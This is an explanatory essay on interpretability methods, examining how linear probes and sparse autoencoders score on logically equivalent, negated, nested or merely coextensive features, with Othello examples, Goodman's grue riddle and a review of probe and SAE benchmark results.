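# Whether interpretability methods recover logically equivalent features equally well

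## When two features are logically equivalent

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Researchers often examine the numbers a network computes between input and output to find out which properties of the input they encode, such as whether a sentence is in French or whether a certain square of a game board holds a black disc. One common tool, the linear probe, is a simple classifier trained with labels to predict one property chosen in advance. Another, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a small network trained without labels in the hope that it will reveal the properties the larger network uses.

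Probes and SAEs both face the difficulty that one fact can have many descriptions. In the board game Othello, one player has the black discs and the other has the white, so each disc can be described by its color or by whether it belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. A network trained on the game might encode either or both, and a researcher might look for either. Whether they find such interchangeable features equally well is mostly an experimental question, but part of the answer follows from logic alone and depends on how exactly the two descriptions are interchangeable.

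### Activations, directions and latents

At each layer, a network computes a vector of numbers $h(x)$ from the input $x$, called the activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses "feature" to mean certain directions in the space of activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and Bussmann, 2025) uses it to mean interpretable properties of the input that the model computes. This section uses the second meaning, because only properties can be true or false of an input, and so only properties can be logically equivalent. A network may or may not have a direction for a given feature.

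The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features have directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says roughly that a feature corresponds to a fixed vector $v$, that the projection $v \cdot h(x)$ measures approximately how strongly the feature is present, and that adding $v$ to the activation or subtracting it shifts the network's behaviour accordingly. The strong version holds that every feature is best represented this way, so an activation is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions. The weak version holds that only some features are best represented this way. The survey finds support for the weak version in the success of linear probes and in experiments that steer a model along a single direction, and it lists enough nonlinear counterexamples to rule out a universal law.

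A linear probe takes the hypothesis at its word. It computes

$$p(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ fits the labels. The probe answers "yes" wherever $w \cdot h + b$ is positive, so it divides the space of activations with a single flat boundary.

An SAE has two parts, an encoder that turns an activation into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and a decoder that rebuilds the activation from the list. In the set-up of Bricken and colleagues, the value of unit $i$ and the rebuilt activation are

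$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat h = b_d + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so each unit is either off or positive. Such a unit, with its value $f_i$ and its direction $d_i$, is a latent, and the directions together form a feature dictionary. Training adjusts the matrix $W_e$, the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ and all the directions to make the loss

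$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)$$

as small as possible on average over a large set of activations. The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The other penalises the total of the latents' values, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The SAE should have few latents active on each input (the average number active is called L0), but the loss penalises the sum of their values instead. Barez and colleagues explain that a count has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so training cannot use it to adjust the weights. They also explain that the directions usually have length one because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking all its values and lengthening all its directions to compensate.

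Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. They wanted more latents than neurons because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

This loss rewards accurate reconstruction from a small total of latent values. It has no term for meaning, so any way of describing the inputs that achieves such a reconstruction gets a low loss.

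### Formulas that agree on every input

Two formulas are logically equivalent if no possible input makes one true and the other false. For example, if A means "this Othello square holds a black disc" and B means "it holds a white disc", then "not (A or B)" and "not A and not B" are equivalent because both mean that the square is empty.

Probing cannot distinguish two logically equivalent features. A probe is trained on pairs of an activation and a label, and the formulas for both features give the same label for every input. The loss is therefore the same function of $w$ and $b$, with the same minimum, and the resulting probe has the same accuracy on every test set. If two training runs gave different scores, the cause would be the random starting point or the order of the examples. The same argument applies to nonlinear probes and to SAEs. An SAE is trained without labels, but researchers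 compare its latents with labels afterwards, and that comparison also gives the same result for both formulas.

A network might work out that a square is empty by computing "A or B" and inverting the result, or by inverting A and B separately and then combining them. Two networks that use different methods differ in their intermediate steps, such as "A or B" and "not A", which are features with different labels that a researcher can probe for separately. There is no further fact about the end product, "the square is empty", for a probe to find.

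Whether a method recovers equivalent features equally well is a trivial question when the features are strictly equivalent. The question is substantive only when the features' labels differ but are logically related, or when the labels match only because of the data at hand. Four such relations come up in practice.

### Negations, rival pairs and nested features

A feature and its negation are the simplest case. "The sentence is in French" and "the sentence is not in French" carry the same information, but their labels are opposite on every input. A linear probe detects both equally well, because replacing $w$ and $b$ with $-w$ and $-b$ turns a probe for French into a probe for not-French that makes the same mistakes.

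For an SAE the difference is large, because a latent cannot be negative. Suppose that the network adds a vector $v$ to its activation whenever the sentence is in French. Write $A = 1$ for a French sentence and $A = 0$ for any other. Then

$$h = b + A\,v = (b + v) + (1 - A)(-v).$$

The expression on the left uses a latent that fires on French sentences. The expression on the right uses a different offset and a latent that has the opposite direction and fires on all other sentences. Both describe the same activations, but if one sentence in fifty is French, the not-French latent is active forty-nine times as often and adds forty-nine times as much to the sparsity penalty.

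Colour and ownership in Othello have a less direct connection, because each needs a third feature to yield the other. For an occupied square the possibilities are these:

| The disc is black | Black is to move | The disc belongs to the player to move |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |

Any two of the columns colour, turn and ownership determine the third, so the sets {colour, turn} and {ownership, turn} are interdefinable, meaning that a reader can compute either set from the other by logic alone. Colour and ownership are not interdefinable without turn. If Black is to move in half of the positions, whatever the disc's colour, then knowing only the colour leaves both values of ownership equally likely.

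Interdefinable sets of features can differ above all in their geometry. Imagine a network whose activation shifts along one direction when the disc is black and along another when Black is to move, and does nothing else. Colour has a direction in this network, but ownership doesn't, because it is the negation of the exclusive or (XOR) of colour and turn, and no flat boundary separates the cases of an XOR. Another network could have directions for ownership and turn but not for colour. A third could have directions for all three, with one feature moving the activation much more than the others. All these networks carry the same information, but a linear probe might read a given feature easily in one and be unable to read it in another. Bricken and colleagues recall a practical example from a network trained on Othello, in which Li and colleagues had found features that seemed to have no directions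 until Nanda and colleagues redescribed them in a way that gave them directions.

Logically equivalent features can differ in ease of recovery only when the readout's power is limited. A sufficiently powerful readout could find colour and turn in the activation, look up the table above and output ownership, whether or not the network ever computed ownership itself. *Towards Monosemanticity* raises a related worry, that stronger dictionary-learning algorithms might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot access. This is one reason it used an SAE, whose encoder resembles the layers of the network under study and should have about the same power.

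Nested features behave differently again. Let G be the general feature "the sentence is in a Romance language" and S the specific feature "the sentence is in French". Every French sentence is a Romance sentence. One may describe the data with the pair G and S, or else with S and the remainder R, "in a Romance language but not French". These pairs are interdefinable as well, but the translation between them involves no XOR. Written as zeros and ones, $R = G - S$ and $G = R + S$, which are linear formulas, and they carry over to the activations. If the network adds a vector $g$ for Romance languages and a further vector $s$ for French, then

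$$h = b + G\,g + S\,s = b + R\,g + S\,(g + s).$$

As long as $g$ and $s$ point in different directions, a linear probe can read off all three features, though noise may make one easier to read than another. The two descriptions differ in sparsity. On a French sentence, the pair G and S has two active features, while the pair R and S has only one. On a Spanish sentence, each pair has one. The direction for "French" also changes, from $s$ in the first pair to $g + s$ in the second, so a researcher who compares directions may conclude that two SAEs have learned different features for French when they only divide up the same vectors differently. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that specific latents fire in place of a general one, as S does when paired with R, in every language-model SAE it tested, and attributes the effect to hierarchical features.

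### Features that agree only on the data

The last relation depends on which inputs happen to be in the dataset, whereas logic guarantees the earlier ones. Two features are coextensive on a dataset when they are true of exactly the same inputs in it, whatever they mean. If a researcher collects Othello positions but, through a sampling quirk, keeps only those with Black to move, only two rows of the table remain. In both rows, "the disc is black" and "the disc belongs to the player to move" have the same value. The argument about identical labels then applies in full to this dataset, even though the features are not logically equivalent.

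In a two-dimensional toy example, suppose the network adds $(1, 0)$ to its activation when the disc is black and $(0, 1)$ when the disc belongs to the player to move. If Black is always to move, the only activations in the data are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Three probes with offset $b = -1$ and weights $(2, 0)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ all score $-1$ on the first activation and $+1$ on the second, so they fit the labels equally well. If training also penalises large weights, as it often does, it will produce the probe with weights $(1, 1)$, which is a probe for neither feature in particular.

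Now suppose the disc is black and White is to move. The activation is $(1, 0)$, and the three scores are $+1$, $-1$ and $0$. The scores show that the probe with weights $(2, 0)$ tracks colour and the probe with weights $(0, 2)$ tracks ownership, while the probe that training would have preferred favours neither class. Any number of extra positions with Black to move would have failed to reveal this difference.

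An SAE does no better on the original data. It could use two latents with the value 1 each, one for colour and one for ownership, or a single latent along the diagonal with the value $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. Both options reconstruct the data perfectly, but the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2 for the two latents and to 1.41 for the single one, so the loss is lower with the merged latent. The same holds for any two coextensive features whose directions are not parallel, because the length of a sum of two vectors is then less than the sum of their lengths. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, makes the general point that, without additional assumptions, an unsupervised reconstruction objective cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the activations. The sparsity penalty is one such assumption, and here it favours merging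 the features.

The merged latent still needs a name, because an SAE produces only numbers and directions. Coextension causes most trouble in practice at this naming step. In the usual procedure, as Barez and colleagues describe it, automated pipelines collect the inputs that activate a latent most strongly and infer from them what the latent stands for. If all the French text in a corpus comes from parliamentary debates, and all the parliamentary debates are in French, then "French", "parliamentary debate" and "French parliamentary debate" fit those inputs equally well, and the person or model writing the label picks one.

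Testing the label does not always help. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a common test. A language model writes a description of a latent from examples, then predicts which sequences in unseen text activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions. Descriptions that pick out the wrong sequences score badly, but if the unseen text comes from the same corpus, "French" and "parliamentary debate" lead to the same predictions and earn the same score. A perfect score for one is therefore no evidence against the other. Bricken and colleagues say that a description of when a latent is active should make sense on a diverse dataset, possibly including synthetic or out-of-distribution examples made to test it. A French recipe and a parliamentary debate in English would be enough to decide between the two labels.

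Relatedly, Barez and colleagues caution that even a direction that demonstrably steers a model's behaviour may be only one of many internal structures that correspond to the same concept. Several descriptions may fit one latent, and each may also fit other structures in the network.

### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" is an older, philosophical example of interdefinable descriptions with unequal standing. In the version presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, all the emeralds examined before some time $t$ have been green. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before $t$ and is green, or is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, and the same evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the two hypotheses make incompatible predictions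 about the first emerald someone examines after $t$.

Whether the definition of "green" or "grue" mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. Goodman made this point in answer to the objection that "grue" is an artificial compound with a date hidden in it. He defined a companion term, "bleen", with the colours exchanged. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before $t$, and otherwise bleen". The definitions are symmetrical, so no rule about the form or meaning of the words can single out "green" and "blue" as the legitimate pair.

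The Othello case has the same logical form as grue. Among things that are green or blue, a thing is grue exactly when "it is green" and "someone examined it before $t$" are both true or both false. A disc belongs to the player to move exactly when "it is black" and "it is Black's turn" are both true or both false. The disc's colour corresponds to green, its ownership to grue, and the turn to the date. A dataset in which it is always Black's turn corresponds to the evidence collected before $t$.

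Goodman's solution was entrenchment. He favoured "green" over "grue" because people have used "green", and terms with the same extension, in many more past generalisations. This works less well for networks, whose useful categories need not be the ones humans use. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) applies Goodman's problem to the features behind adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them). Because humans cannot comprehend these features, the paper counts them as non-natural in the philosopher W. V. Quine's sense. Similarly, "black" is the more familiar word in Othello, but "mine" might be more useful to a network that has to choose moves for both sides.

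Green and grue are symmetric in their definitions, but a network's activations need not share that symmetry. A network can have a direction for ownership and none for colour, and a researcher can check this, which Goodman's emeralds do not allow. An SAE is not a neutral way to check, even though it is trained without labels and so carries no human vocabulary. Leask and Bussmann moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and found the smaller dictionaries incomplete. They also trained further SAEs, which they call meta-SAEs, and concluded from these that latents are not atomic. They therefore doubt that SAEs find a unique and complete list of basic features. *Standard SAEs might be incoherent*, a forum post from a 2024 research programme, argues that even one fixed dictionary can yield different explanations of the same activations with equal L0 and equal reconstruction error. Where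 the loss does favour one description over another, as with French and not-French, this is partly because of the penalty on latent values, which the researcher chose. If an SAE finds ownership rather than colour, the result is therefore evidence about both the network and the loss function.

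## What counts as recovering a feature, and how probes and dictionaries are scored

If a researcher reports that colour is easy to find in an Othello network and ownership is hard, the activations might carry no information about ownership, they might carry it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or a probe might read it even though no single SAE latent matches it. Each possibility needs its own score. Activations always carry the same amount of information about two interdefinable sets of features, but one set can be easier for a probe to read, or have matching latents when the other has none.

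### Present and usable information

Shannon's mutual information $I(h;Y)$ measures how much an activation $h$ reduces the uncertainty about a feature $Y$ for an observer with unlimited computing power. It depends only on how $Y$ sorts the inputs into groups, whatever names the groups have. The interdefinable sets {colour, turn} and {ownership, turn} sort them identically, so for an occupied square

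$$I(h;\{\text{colour, turn}\}) = I(h;\{\text{ownership, turn}\})$$

in every layer of every network. Colour and ownership taken alone need not tie, because a network might encode colour and nothing about the turn.

Mutual information is a poor guide to what anyone can do with an activation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who cannot do the computation. The paper's remedy is to fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors that the reader may use and to measure information relative to that family:

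$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log f[h](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h)$ is the lowest average log loss that any permitted predictor can reach with the activation, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the lowest that any can reach without it. The second minus the first is the usable information, or V-information. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, this equals Shannon's mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear probes, $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h)$ is the target of probe training, so the loss of a well-trained probe on fresh data estimates it. *Conditional probing* (2021) builds on the same definition to measure the usable information in an activation beyond a baseline.

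Computation can create usable information, as decrypting a message does, even though no function of $h$ can have more Shannon mutual information with $Y$ than $h$ itself has. A later layer can therefore hold more usable information about ownership than the earlier layer it is computed entirely from.

In the Othello network with one direction for colour and another for turn, for example, the activations are the corners of a square if all four combinations of colour and turn are equally common. A linear probe can predict either feature with confidence arbitrarily close to 100%, so the activations hold one bit of usable information about each. For ownership, the linear probe with the lowest loss predicts 50% for every activation, which gives zero bits. Adding the bits for each feature separately gives two for {colour, turn} and one for {ownership, turn}.

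The gap disappears if one linear classifier with four outputs predicts both features of a set jointly. Its four classes are the four corners, however they are labeled, so both sets yield two bits. Interdefinable sets can therefore score equally when their features are predicted jointly but differently when they are predicted separately, even if the readout is linear in both cases.

Usable information does not guarantee a matching latent either. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted angular reconstruction error with an AUROC of 0.925, but no individual SAE latent passed the study's validation criteria for that property. AUROC, or AUC, is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

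### What the probe contributes

The larger the family of permitted probes, the greater the risk that a probe learns the task itself instead of reading out a feature already present in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves its whole input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They proposed control tasks as a check. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probe to output that tag wherever the word occurred. The probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

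On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points and raised selectivity to 16.6. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking based on accuracy. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe was less accurate (96.6%) than on the first but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's higher accuracy may come from easier access to the word's identity.

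A control task is useful only if it rules out the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from earlier in the chain, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

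Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and its accuracy on random ones, has limits even on the kind of task it was designed for. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

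Control tasks detect probes that memorise labels, but a probe can compute one interdefinable feature from the others without memorising anything. For example, a probe with two hidden units can compute ownership from the directions for colour and turn, and two units are far too few to memorise thousands of random labels. The probe would therefore be accurate and selective even on a network that never combined colour with turn, where a linear probe would correctly fail.

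Researchers also compare a trained network with one that has the same architecture and random weights. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) does this for nine image networks, measuring how much of each layer's input a decoder can rebuild from the layer's output. In layers with a real bottleneck, wider decoders kept recovering more, so the paper treats each score as a lower bound. The difference between trained and random weights was more stable, with the same sign for the linear decoder and the widest one in 18 of 20 cases. A comparison with a baseline may therefore hold even when changing the readout alters both raw scores.

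### Matching latents to features

Scoring latents starts with a list of features that they might match. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, wrote such lists for networks trained on chess and Othello. For Othello, the list has 128 entries, one for each colour on each of the 64 squares. A latent counts as "on" when its value exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum:

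$$\phi_{i,t}(h) = 1 \ \text{ if } f_i(h) > t\, f_i^{\max}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

The F1 score compares these on-and-off values with the labels of a feature $g$. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of positive inputs on which the latent fires), which works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. Coverage takes the best latent for each feature in the list $\mathcal G$ and averages:

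$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_t\max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};g).$$

Board reconstruction allows several latents to share the work. On 1,000 training games, Karvonen and colleagues found all latents with a precision of at least 0.95 for some feature. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a feature was present whenever any of its high-precision latents fired:

$$\mathcal P_g = 1 \ \text{ if } \phi_{i,t}(h)=1 \text{ for some latent } i \text{ with high precision for } g, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

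The score is the F1 of the predicted board against the real one, ignoring empty squares and averaged over positions using the best $t$.

Karvonen and colleagues warn that both scores are sensitive to the researcher's preconceptions. The three made-up dictionaries below show how sensitive they are. The examples assume that a disc on a given square is black half the time, regardless of whose turn it is, and that each player is to move half the time. Every latent detects its feature perfectly, and "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player to move.

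| Latents | Best-latent F1 for "black disc" | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| black; white | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| mine; yours; Black to move | 0.50 | 0 |
| black with Black to move; black with White to move; the same two for white | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Anyone can work out the colour from any of these dictionaries, but the ownership dictionary gets no credit for reconstruction because "mine" is right about "black" only half the time. Its best-latent score is even lower than the 0.67 that a latent for "this square is occupied" would earn, although that latent does not distinguish black from white. The dictionary of combined latents reconstructs the board perfectly because the rule joins latents with "or" and each of them is always right when it fires. If the list used ownership instead of colour, the first two rows would swap scores. A low score on colour alone therefore does not show whether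 an SAE failed to capture the board or described it in other terms.

### Negation and prevalence

F1 can give a feature and its negation different scores for the same errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 inputs are in French, and a latent fires on 80 of them and on 20 others. As a detector of French, it has 80 true positives, 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, so its F1 is $160/200 = 0.80$. If not firing is counted as detecting "not French", the latent makes the same 40 errors, still 20 of each kind, but has 880 true positives, so its F1 is $1760/1800 \approx 0.98$.

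A latent that is always on shows what these numbers are worth:

| | F1 for "French" | F1 for "not French" | Balanced accuracy for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The French latent (silence means "not French") | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| A latent that is always on | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive inputs and the accuracy on negative inputs. Negating the feature swaps the two, so the average stays the same. AUROC also stays the same if the researcher reverses the sign of the score.

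In general, an always-on latent has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$ for a feature with prevalence $p$. This affects coverage, which counts only firings as "yes". A dictionary with the French latent above and an always-on latent would score 0.80 for "French" and 0.95 for "not French", although the always-on latent, which gets the higher score, carries no information.

The researcher can use a symmetric score or match the prevalence of the two features. If the latent's error rates stay the same on a sample of 500 French and 500 other inputs, its F1 becomes 0.88 for "French" and 0.90 for "not French". Colour and ownership have nearly equal prevalence in the made-up game above, so prevalence has little effect on the gap between their F1 scores. "A Romance language" and "a Romance language other than French" may differ considerably in prevalence, in which case part of any gap in F1 comes from that difference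 rather than from recovery.

### SAE latents against linear probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the largest direct comparison of SAE latents with ordinary probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, on subjects from grammar to news headlines, and took activations at the last token of each text, mainly from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE probes, they kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative training examples and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks.

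To imitate a practitioner's choice, Kantamneni and colleagues selected the method with the best validation AUC for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the options and once without, and then compared the test AUCs. With ample, balanced data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also had no advantage on average when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced, or labels were wrong. For wrong labels, the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

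On eight datasets with shifted test data, logistic regression generally did better than interpretable latents, despite the hope that the latents would carry over better to new kinds of input. One latent seemed to detect the phrase "living room", with an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but only 0.64 on French ones. In English data, "mentions a living room" and "contains the English words *living room*" apply to the same texts, and the latent matched the second, narrower description.

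In one practical case of negation, the best single latent for "this historical figure is male" had the automatic description "references to female individuals". A logistic regression can classify well by giving such a latent a negative weight, but the latent would score poorly on a best-latent F1 that counts firings as "yes".

The choice of baseline changed the results considerably. A 2024 Anthropic report had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that pooled latents over all tokens of a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues pooled latents in this way and kept last-token baselines, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% after they added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) compare this result with a more favourable one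 that used last-token baselines. They conclude that the baseline matters but cannot account for the whole disagreement unless the model, data and classifier also match.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, objects that evaluations with clean labels and little distribution shift may underestimate SAEs. Kantamneni's team tested SAEs with label noise and shifted data and found that they had no advantage. But the team used only eight shifted datasets, so the objection may still hold for messier applications.

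With natural datasets, errors in the labels could also affect the scores. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known features. Logistic probes on the 4,096 most frequent features reached a mean F1 of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. Label errors therefore cannot explain the gap, but the probes had more information. Each probe was trained on labels for its own feature, while labels were used only to select and weigh the SAE's latents after training. The result applies directly to a researcher who already has labels and wants a classifier, but it is weaker evidence of how well SAEs discover features that nobody thought to label. To measure discovery, it would be better to compare SAEs with another unsupervised method, while probes would be better compared with a supervised dictionary computed from labelled attributes.

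The number of latents also needs to match. In Kantamneni's experiments, probes with more latents did better, so comparing one latent for colour with 128 for ownership would partly measure the effect of using more latents. Choosing the best of many thousands of latents also requires fresh test data, since some will fit a finite sample by luck. The simplest way to compare equivalent features is to change only the feature and hold fixed the inputs, the labels' role, the number of latents and the type of readout.

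### Isolating a concept and disentangling it

A latent can fire on the right inputs and still affect other concepts when a researcher edits it. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested for this using sentences generated from a grammar, with 382,459 for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence was labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). The researchers could control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, occurred together. They trained several kinds of SAE and a set of linear probes on activations from the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

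Their main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept $z_j$ in a set $Z$, one finds the latent whose values correlate best with it, and then averages:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_j \max_i \mathrm{corr}(f_i, z_j).$$

The team computed the score separately for each value of a concept, averaged over the values, and then averaged over the concepts. Probes clearly beat SAEs until the correlation between the two chosen values reached about 0.9, though the probes' scores held steady only up to about 0.5. A decline is expected when two features apply to nearly the same inputs. One SAE variant, trained on the differences between pairs of inputs, kept a steady score even at a correlation of 1, but its training also assumes that only a few concepts change within each pair.

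A low MCC can mean that latents mix several concepts or that each concept is spread over several latents. Two further scores tell these apart. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of latent $i$ for predicting concept $j$, scaled so that the shares in each sum add up to one. Then disentanglement $D_i$ and completeness $C_j$ are

$$D_i = 1+\sum_j R_{ij}\log R_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1+\sum_i R_{ij}\log R_{ij}.$$

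For the scores to range from 0 to 1, the logarithm's base must be the number of concepts for $D_i$ and the number of latents for $C_j$. With four latents, a concept that depends on only one has a completeness of 1. If it depends equally on two, its completeness is 0.5, and if it depends equally on all four, it is 0. Disentanglement is calculated the same way for each latent across the concepts, and is high when the latent helps to predict only one concept.

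The SAEs had high disentanglement and low completeness. Most latents were specific to one concept, but a classifier's performance on a concept generally levelled off only after it used about ten latents. Mueller and colleagues predicted from the high disentanglement that editing a concept's best latent would not affect unrelated concepts.

The interventions contradicted the prediction. The team set each concept's best latent to five times its maximum value and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept's log-odds. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in unrelated ones. Its mean ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE, the model and the correlation in the training data. A ratio below 1 means that the side effects added up to more than the intended effect, not that any one of them was larger. The side effects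 were widespread. Editing two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects ($R^2$ of at least 0.98), so the side effects did not come from latents interfering with each other.

The experiment covers only four concepts in sentences from a grammar, and the latent that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one the model uses to express it. Still, the experiment distinguishes how well a latent tracks a concept from what editing that latent does, and a correlation score does not. The best latents for two equivalent features can have equal correlations even if editing them has different effects.

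### Whether benchmark scores track quality

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show that these scores can be misleading. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, three types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. For BatchTopK, one of these three, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions.

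On real activations, mostly from Gemma-2-2B, the team compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the dictionary stayed at or near its random starting values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Randomising the language model instead of the SAE raises a similar worry. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe experiments in which SAEs trained on randomised models had aggregate scores similar to those of SAEs from trained models in several settings.

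Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six scores from SAEBench, a standard suite of SAE tests. He could check three of them against the truth by training 35 SAEs on the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, which he co-wrote. He used two measures of these SAEs' true quality. The first pairs latents with true features and averages the cosine similarity of their directions. It is also called MCC, though Mueller's MCC compares values instead of directions. The second is the F1 of each latent's firing against its best-matching feature.

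A latent can do well on one of these scores and poorly on the other. In the earlier example of nested features, an SAE that pairs "French" with "Romance but not French" has a French latent with the direction $g+s$ instead of $s$. The latent fires on exactly the French sentences, so its F1 is 1. But if $g$ and $s$ are orthogonal unit vectors, its cosine similarity to $s$ is only $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, below a threshold of 0.8. The direction score therefore penalises the SAE for using an interdefinable description.

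Sparse probing was the best of the benchmark scores. It measures how accurately a classifier predicts a feature from the $k$ most useful latents. The table gives its rank correlation with the direction score, where 1 would mean that both rank the SAEs identically.

| What the classifier predicts | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A Boolean combination of two or three | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |

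With 16 latents, the single-feature tasks became too easy, and nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 even though the direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On combinations, 16 latents were a better guide than one. The best $k$ therefore depends on whether the label is an underlying feature or a combination of features, which is usually what a researcher with two interdefinable descriptions is trying to find out.

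Two other scores did badly. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on misleading data and measures how much of its bias disappears after switching off the latents responsible. With ten latents switched off, an SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 switched off, the score's correlation with the direction score was $-0.64$. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off latents for one class spares classifiers for related classes. At its usual setting of ten latents, its correlation with the direction score was $-0.03$. On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 latents switched off, both scores fell during SAE training, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin advises against using either score.

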